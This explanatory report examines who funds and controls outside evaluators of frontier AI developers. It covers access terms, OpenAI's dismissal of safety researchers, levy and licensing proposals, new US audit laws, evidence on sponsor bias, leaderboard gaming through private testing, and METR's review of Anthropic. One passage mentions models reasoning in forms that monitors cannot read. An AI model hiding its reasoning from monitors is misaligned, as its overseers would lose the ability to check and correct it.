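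Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Trial periods are normal when a company starts working with someone it doesn't fully trust, but here the company would make that decision just after SecureBio has assessed it. This gives SecureBio an obvious reason to avoid writing a harsh review, though it may still be willing to write one.

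METR's review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October, five days after the new terms were announced. METR therefore probably did much of the work before the terms were public. Readers need to know which terms applied to each assessment, since the developer's current policy may not be the one the evaluator worked under.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

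Evaluators also depend on employees who know where the relevant records are and will explain them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

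Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

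Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards. She still saw the three dismissals as a warning to anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust". In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, which asked it to keep its commitment to outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with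 others in the field.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and the dismissed employees have an interest in protecting their reputations. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what information they allegedly mishandled or how. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that the company's record of earlier departures makes scepticism reasonable. That record is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't show what happened in these three cases.

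The dismissals could weaken outside assessments even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who saw an investigation's main contact lose his job may answer only what an evaluator asks. METR and Redwood obtained the fuller transcripts because they noticed something was missing. In other cases they might not notice, and a frightened colleague who knew about the gap would have little reason to tell them. The private interviews METR proposes would help, but they offer little protection when only two or three people could have known what the evaluator learned.

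The letter asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi considers the quality of those rules a key early test of OpenAI's intentions. Clear rules would also help people judge any future dismissal, because the company would have to cite a rule that already existed.

Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its relationship with METR. It doesn't seem to have done so. METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, but the work may have begun before the dismissals, so this is only weak evidence about the period after them. OpenAI added an embedded assessor, Goodfire, in November. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, so outsiders don't know what it thinks of how OpenAI treated its contacts.

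### What the companies need to protect

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. An evaluator that works with several rivals learns things about each that the others would want to know. Reuters reports that the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors. This fear is realistic because the same small group of people moves between developers and evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI may also soon sell shares to the public, and a leaked training method could affect what investors will pay.

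An evaluator can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. But it is a small organisation, and anyone who wanted several developers' secrets might find it easier to attack METR than each company.

Some of the proposed protections would make the assessments worse. Having company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work would make leaks less likely, but staff would find it much harder to speak freely. Barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time would give them fewer opportunities to carry secrets between rivals, but would also make them less able to compare companies. An evaluation organisation with a team at only one developer would also depend more heavily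 on staying there.

Withholding customer data is easier to justify. People and businesses give AI companies private conversations, medical questions and unpublished code, and most have not agreed to let a non-profit read them. Anthropic keeps this data from METR, along with legally privileged information. The restriction makes it harder to study how people misuse released models, but it should have little effect on measuring how fast the company's own research is moving.

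The companies' best argument is that publishing too much could speed up their competitors. To show convincingly that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, an evaluator might have to describe which tasks the models do, what tools they use and how much computing power they need. A rival could use that description to accelerate its own research. People who want AI development to slow down therefore have a reason to support some secrecy.

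But readers may need the same details to judge whether a claim of acceleration is true. Suppose a company's research output doubles in a year while its use of computing power rises by 60%. If output increases in proportion to computing power, the extra computing accounts for a 60% gain, and everything else, including help from AI, accounts for only a further 25% (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25). The company can truthfully report that output doubled without giving the computing figure, but readers then can't tell whether AI contributed much.

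An evaluator that sees the figure can do the calculation and publish only the conclusion. This is probably the best way to protect a real trade secret, as long as the evaluator discloses that something is missing and whether it matters. But readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement about evidence they can't see. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The more a report relies on secret evidence, the more it matters whether the evaluator is afraid of losing that access.

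Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture, the basic design of the network, even from METR. The architecture is among the most valuable things a competitor could learn. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about whether people could lose control of AI systems. Korbak's concern about monitoring is an example. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, METR might notice that the written reasoning had become less informative but be unable to find out why.

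## The case for pooled, public or legally required funding

METR depends on donors, Epoch AI relies partly on clients, and both need access that developers grant by choice. Because any of these parties can withdraw its money or access, some people conclude that evaluators can't make themselves independent, however good their policies are. They want companies to pay for assessments through a separate institution that decides which assessors get the money.

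Who chooses the assessor can matter as much as who pays. Suppose a developer has weak safeguards, and each of five honest auditors has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If an outside body assigns one auditor, the developer has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the developer can hire all five and publish only the report it likes best, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵, if the auditors' mistakes are unrelated). Kalkar and colleagues point out that banks shopped around among credit rating agencies in much the same way before 2008.

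### A common fund

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each developer would pay in a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set the standards for assessors, then select and pay them. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies must.

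At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million is more than METR spent in 2024. The payments would also grow with the industry.

The plan's weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If three members spent $100 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion, the fund would collect $100 million, half of it from the largest member. That company could not pick its own assessor, but it could threaten to leave if the fund kept assigning harsh ones. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund would struggle to impose them on a member that could quit.

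Kalkar and colleagues would require AI developers to pay for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. One public or non-profit body would decide who qualifies as an IVO, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the developers' fees and assign the work. IVOs would bid with a plan for what they would test and what evidence they would need. The administrator would compare the bids on quality first and then on price. A developer could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose the replacement.

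The administrator would pay the IVO in stages as it delivered the work, without seeing the findings. Payment could not depend on a favourable result, and it could not rise with the number of failures found, because that would bias the IVO towards finding them.

This design deals with access better than any voluntary scheme. An arbitrator could order a company to hand over records, and an IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would not pass by withholding information. But many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet, and the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite support only parts of the plan:

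- **Financial audits in the United States.** Public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors. The fees pay for the oversight, while the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves.
- **Financial regulation in Britain.** The Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. This is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues want, but the authority uses it for particular reviews, and sometimes the firm makes the appointment.
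- **Drug approval in the United States.** Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. The agency does the reviews itself, so nobody has to choose an assessor. But Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated with the industry, which gives the companies some influence over how the system works.
- **Meta's Oversight Board.** Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for six years of outside review of its decisions about users' posts. It can't take the money back, but the board needs Meta to top up the trust, so it has the same worry as a charity whose main grant is about to end.

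A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving the scheme, but they could still lobby over the size of the fee, the rules for assessors and who runs the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and IVOs from governing the administrator and have a public body approve its budget. These rules would make influence harder to exert and easier to notice, though an industry that supplies all of a scheme's money will usually have some say in it.

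### Private auditors under an overseer

Brundage and colleagues would rely on private auditors, both businesses and charities, and regulate them as a profession. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would set standards with the government's approval and could take away an auditor's accreditation.

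Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, developers could keep paying auditors directly, and the threat of losing accreditation would partly offset the pressure to please a client. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from one developer and $40 million from all its clients. If it approves the developer's weak safeguards, it keeps the $5 million but risks the $40 million. Counting only one year's income, approving them is worthwhile if the overseer has less than a one in eight chance of finding out. So the overseer would have to inspect much of the auditors' work, and each auditor would need several clients.

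Even a fully independent auditor could not yet rule out significant deception by the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out such deception only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two infeasible for now. Better funding would pay for research on this problem but would not solve it immediately.

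Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from Conrad Stosz and colleagues that bars people from assessing a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. The rule would stop a former Anthropic employee who had kept shares from assessing Anthropic, but it would not cover shares owned by donors such as Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Kalkar and colleagues also say IVOs should not sell companies advice on fixing the problems they find. American law has restricted similar work by financial auditors since 2002, after Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron.

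### Governments as funders and assessors

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as UK AISI, and public employees do the testing. This removes financial ties to developers more completely than a levy would, because the company being tested neither pays nor chooses the assessor. Governments can also fund other evaluators, as UK AISI and the European AI Office have both done with METR.

Public money does not guarantee access to models, though. Anthropic reportedly refused to submit a model to UK AISI, which is publicly funded. A legal right to test models would help the institute more than a larger budget would.

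Governments also have their own reasons to prefer some findings. Ministers seeking AI investment may not want a report that the investors' models are dangerous, while officials who want more money for defence may be too quick to accept one. Ministers and officials also decide a public institute's next budget, so its staff could face the same pressure as an evaluator who needs a donor to renew a grant. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the body overseeing IVOs from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Such caps make it much harder to hire people who could work for OpenAI instead.

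### What the new laws settle

American lawmakers have started to require or encourage outside assessment, but they have mostly left the assessed company as the customer.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Who pays and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | An annual audit of large developers from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | State rules for designating IVOs by 2028, with no duty to hire one | Whoever hires the IVO, including the assessed company |
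| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | An annual audit of large developers | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill | Reports on very large developers at least every six months | The developer chooses from licensed IVOs, with funding rules to follow |

Illinois goes further than California and New York, which regulate frontier developers but don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois requires these audits for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue (Freeman Mathis & Gary, *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, each must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

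Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the only exception is payment for the audit, which can't depend on the result. These rules could disqualify some current evaluators. Anthropic could not use Goodfire as its auditor if it still owns its stake in the company, though OpenAI probably could. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's products would also be a problem if it counts as a financial interest, and METR's free tokens might be too.

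California took a softer approach. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the findings. It must report changes in its funding every year. But nobody has to hire an IVO. An early version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because a court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The law now treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in court.

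A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry could help a buyer find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't fund audits.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most ambitious of these measures, but it is still a bill. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was pending in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced.

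The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers (at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue) would have to hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers (at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue) would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. The second review is much more valuable because a company could pass the first by faithfully following a weak framework.

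The bill is less ambitious about payment. A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's results. The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to a new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would also grant the licences. Large developers would pay fees to the government, but only to cover the cost of registering them. A future Congress could expand those fees into a levy like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose.

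The bill does more to protect access and publication. The developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO would report any important limits on what it saw. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep unfavourable findings from the government. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days and explain the redactions. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary could read the full report and rule on it, whereas Anthropic's voluntary terms with METR give no third party that power.

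An IVO would also have a strong reason not to be lenient. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the licence would also make the IVO dependent on the government. The bill lists a loss of independence from the AI industry as grounds for revoking a licence, but not a loss of political independence. The Department of Commerce's usual job is also to promote American business.

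The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing private specialists makes use of their expertise and capacity, and avoids writing into law technical standards that would soon go out of date. It also praises competition among them. Competition would improve the work if customers wanted thorough assessments, but here the customers would be the companies being assessed. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill does too little to establish the office that would have to run the system. A weak office would struggle to notice lenient IVOs, and the system relies on IVOs fearing the loss of their licences.

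If it passed, the bill could also replace stronger state rules. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, and names the Illinois law as one target. Developers would then follow a single set of rules, but the date of the first compulsory audit would depend on Congress.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates no legal duty. WFAE reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That promise does not settle who chooses the evaluator or who pays. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as endorsing the current system, in which companies pick and pay their own evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that shifting the balance of power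 would take legal mandates that also specify how extensive the evaluations must be.

### What an audit mandate would not pay for

None of the new laws would necessarily pay for measuring how fast AI is improving. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer obeys the law. A developer whose AI systems had doubled the speed of its research could pass that audit, and the auditor would have no duty to measure or publish the speedup. Estimating time horizons or maintaining the ECI takes years of work covering many companies, including Chinese ones that an American mandate may not reach.

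The IVOs in Kalkar and colleagues' design would be no better suited to tracking AI progress. Each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, not to a whole family of models. This rule is sensible for certifying a tutoring program, but a capability indicator has to compare many models over time. The closest their plan comes to supporting tracking is a part of the fund that would give open, time-limited grants for methods and training. Another part would pay for public reports that combine findings from many assessments. A legislature that wanted to fund tracking could reserve a fixed share of a levy for it. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, a 10% share would provide $10 million annually.

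The government might learn much more about acceleration than the public would. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send the government summaries of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months, and IVOs would assess those risks too. The IVO reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so outsiders would have to rely on the redacted versions.

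Changing how evaluators are funded would also not remove the ties between people, because a neutral administrator would have to choose from the same small group of evaluators. Rotation helps when there are many qualified firms, but if only three can assess a frontier developer, each will soon be assessing the same developer again. Kalkar and colleagues propose training and certification, which would bring in new people, but only over several years.

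### The reply from voluntary organisations

Organisations such as METR can start work without waiting for a legislature. METR had staff inside Anthropic in October 2026, while the first Illinois audits will begin in 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will grow more than fivefold between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of those audits. The FRONTIER Act could easily take as long. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs, and the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable licence was granted.

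Voluntary organisations can also disclose more to the public, since they publish their own reports. In Illinois, the developer must publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, within 30 days of receiving the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the public would get a formal statement of each assessment's scope, result and limits, while the full report would go to the company and the overseer.

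This is a good argument for keeping voluntary trackers, but a poor one against a legal right of access. The new measures allow a developer to pay its assessor but don't appear to require it, so METR could in principle do the required audits and still refuse fees. METR would have to meet the rules on financial interests, perhaps by paying for the tokens it uses. It would then have access that a company couldn't withdraw out of annoyance, although the company could still hire another assessor the following year.

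History offers some support for starting voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association, which became the first of the TÜV bodies that now test cars and medical devices. But that association also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could cost it money, whereas AI evaluators have no such financial stake in being right. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually offer developers lower premiums for credible assessments, which would require clear liability laws. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Small non-profits might refuse the work without that protection, but with it, the main penalty for a careless assessment would be the possible loss of their licence.

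## Whether the payer changes the finding

METR refuses developers' fees because it expects them to affect an evaluator's judgement, while Epoch AI accepts them because it expects good contract terms and disclosure to prevent that. Each policy depends on a guess about how strongly an interested party's money influences what an assessor reports. Economists and medical researchers have measured this effect in other fields, in one case with a randomised experiment.

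### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, much as AI developers will under the Illinois law. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

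- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the pool paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings.

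The colleges also repeated some of the auditors' measurements at plants under the old rules and found widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of readings just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

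Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. About 44% of the colleges' readings were over the limits, so the auditors had hidden roughly two-thirds of the violations. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and auditors hid around one violation in seven. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

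Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Comparing each auditor's work under the two sets gave much the same result, so the improvement did not come from more honest auditors joining the new scheme. The old rules also included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These safeguards did little good while the plants chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

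The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, because the plants got all the changes as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If nobody checked the auditor's readings, a plant could offset a higher fee with a bribe, and checks would be less effective if lenient auditors still won more customers. METR's refusal of fees resembles only one part of this package. Developers still choose whether to invite METR, and no second evaluator routinely repeats a random sample of its tests.

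### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for longer, mostly by comparing company-funded trials with other trials. Cochrane's 2017 *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

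Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low. It had too little data to say whether sponsorship affected reports of side effects.

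The usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials randomised patients as well as other trials did, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. According to Medical Xpress (2017), sponsors can also influence a study in other ways, such as how they frame the question, design the trial and choose what to publish. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, called these "subtle but systematic biases" that nobody had a validated way to detect (University of Sydney, 2017).

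Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they have a good drug, which would make their results look better even if the trials were unbiased. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, according to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

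Three trials are too few to prove much about Effexor, but Oostrom found the same pattern across her data. On average, a drug appeared 49% more effective in trials sponsored by its maker than in trials of the same drug without that sponsor, according to Drug Discovery News. Oostrom found that publication bias was important, as trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published. She suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial before they know its result, may help.

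More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry, and in 80% of those that also had other funders. The comparison did not match trials by drug, so some of the gap may reflect which trials companies chose to fund alone.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

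The Gujarat findings apply most directly to audits with a pass mark. A factory wants its reading to fall below the limit, and the auditor knows this. An AI developer that must show its safeguards meet a legal standard is in the same position. But a time horizon has no pass mark, and a developer could want a high one to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators. A paid tracker would be less sure which number its client wanted.

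Gujarat's auditors also had few readers. The regulator thought their reports were so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. METR and Epoch AI publish under their own names for readers who look for mistakes, so they have more to lose from a false number than Gujarat's auditors did, or than an auditor that sends its full report only to the developer.

The drug evidence applies more to developers' own test results than to METR's, because drug companies run many of the sponsored trials themselves. OpenAI's announcement of o3's record score on FrontierMath is more like a company-run drug trial than METR's results are. But an outside evaluator can also choose a narrow question or write a lenient conclusion, and not only because of a fee.

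Credit ratings offer evidence on whether the size of a payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is a good reason for Epoch AI to publish what its contracts are worth, as well as who its clients are.

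Arthur Andersen, the most famous example of an auditor's failure, audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. The case shows that a well-known firm with a lot to lose can still fail badly. But people remember Andersen because it failed, so we can't infer from the case how often paid auditors mislead investors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission later argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt that rule.

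### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about special treatment by an AI tracker is over access to private testing on Chatbot Arena, the ranking run by the company now called Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about two million Chatbot Arena contests. They found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. They found no private tests by academic labs.

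Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every score is honest. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but luck in the voting gives it either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. A single test gives 1,200 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, that score is 1,210 unless both copies score 1,190, which happens a quarter of the time. The published score therefore averages 1,205. With five copies, the average is above 1,209.

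More generally, if X₁ to Xₙ are scores from n equally good copies, then

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] > E[X₁]

whenever there is more than one copy and luck affects the scores independently. (E means the average over many repetitions.) If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the leaderboard. They disclosed this, but Cohere stood to gain from rules that helped smaller developers.

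Arena replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer exploits such noise when it publishes the best of several scores.

Arena's objection to the claimed size of the effect was stronger. The study simulated private testing, and its results depended on how much variation in scores the researchers assumed. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since one summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

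Arena also said that any developer could test privately if there was capacity, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes.

Fresh votes correct for luck, as long as the old ones don't dominate the score, but not for choosing the version that Arena's voters like most. The winner out of 27 versions might write in a friendlier style but be no better at mathematics or programming. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That defence is fair if people use its scores to measure what voters prefer, but weaker if they use them to track AI capability in general.

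The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena had skipped over this incentive to choose the best-scoring version in its first reply. He added that hiding the other scores deprived people of useful information about how well a developer was doing.

Private testing also helps developers by giving them more of the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

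Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give reasons to think luck has a smaller effect than it would if the 27 versions were unrelated. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing another one adds less than a full extra chance of a lucky score. In the scenarios they considered, 27 related versions needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

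But even a small bias can change a ranking. Yang and Chen also checked 394 cases where one model ranked just above another on a different leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if nobody had tested in private.

None of this shows that a developer paid for a higher score. The study shows that a tracker's rules can favour developers with many models to test, without anyone falsifying a result. This advantage can distort an acceleration indicator if it changes over time. If every score is 20 points too high, the gains from year to year are still correct. But suppose a developer tests one version in the first year, five in the second and 27 in the third. With the same bell-curve errors as before, its published score would rise by about 12 points in the second year and another 8 in the third, even if its models had not improved.

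### METR's criticism of Anthropic in May 2026

People who defend trackers often point to findings that embarrassed a partner. The strongest example is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

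Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met its threshold, which was roughly whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found several problems with the survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero.
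- **The survey hinted at an answer.** It told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- **Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.** Five employees at first chose something other than the lowest answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
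- **Anthropic miscounted one answer.** One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.

METR also objected that Anthropic had asked the wrong question, because ruling out full automation did not rule out a dangerous acceleration. AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

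METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

The review is especially good evidence because Anthropic could have stopped it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication while the two organisations were piloting the process, but Anthropic did not use it and made no redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never been published.

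METR also does not seem to criticise everything in order to look independent. In its March review of another Anthropic report, it had found the evidence "generally clearly represented".

Still, the criticism in May did Anthropic little harm. METR endorsed the conclusion that mattered most, and Anthropic had released the model months earlier. METR's independence would face a harder test if it found, just before a launch worth billions of dollars, that the model was too dangerous to release.

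### How far an unwelcome finding can clear an evaluator

An unwelcome finding is strong evidence against crude capture, in which an evaluator suppresses anything that could hurt its partner. It is much weaker evidence against mild bias, because a mildly biased evaluator would also publish some criticism. The table illustrates this with a guess about how likely each kind of evaluator is, updated after the evaluator publishes at least one harsh finding in ten assessments.

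| Kind of evaluator | Probability before | Chance of publishing a harsh finding | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it believes | 45% | 95% | 54% |
| Softens some findings | 45% | 80% | 46% |
| Suppresses anything harmful | 10% | 2% | Less than 1% |

The harsh finding almost rules out crude capture but hardly changes the probability of mild bias. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever honest and mildly biased evaluators are both likely to publish some criticism.

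METR's review shows how much room an evaluator has to soften its wording. METR rated problems minor, significant or critical, and used "critical" only for problems severe enough to make it disagree with Anthropic's main conclusion. Because METR had outside evidence for that conclusion, it rated none of the problems critical. It said that without this evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and rated some problems critical if the answers fell short. A stricter reviewer could have judged Anthropic's report only on the evidence in it. METR's choice was reasonable and openly explained, but an evaluator that wanted to be lenient could have made the same choice.

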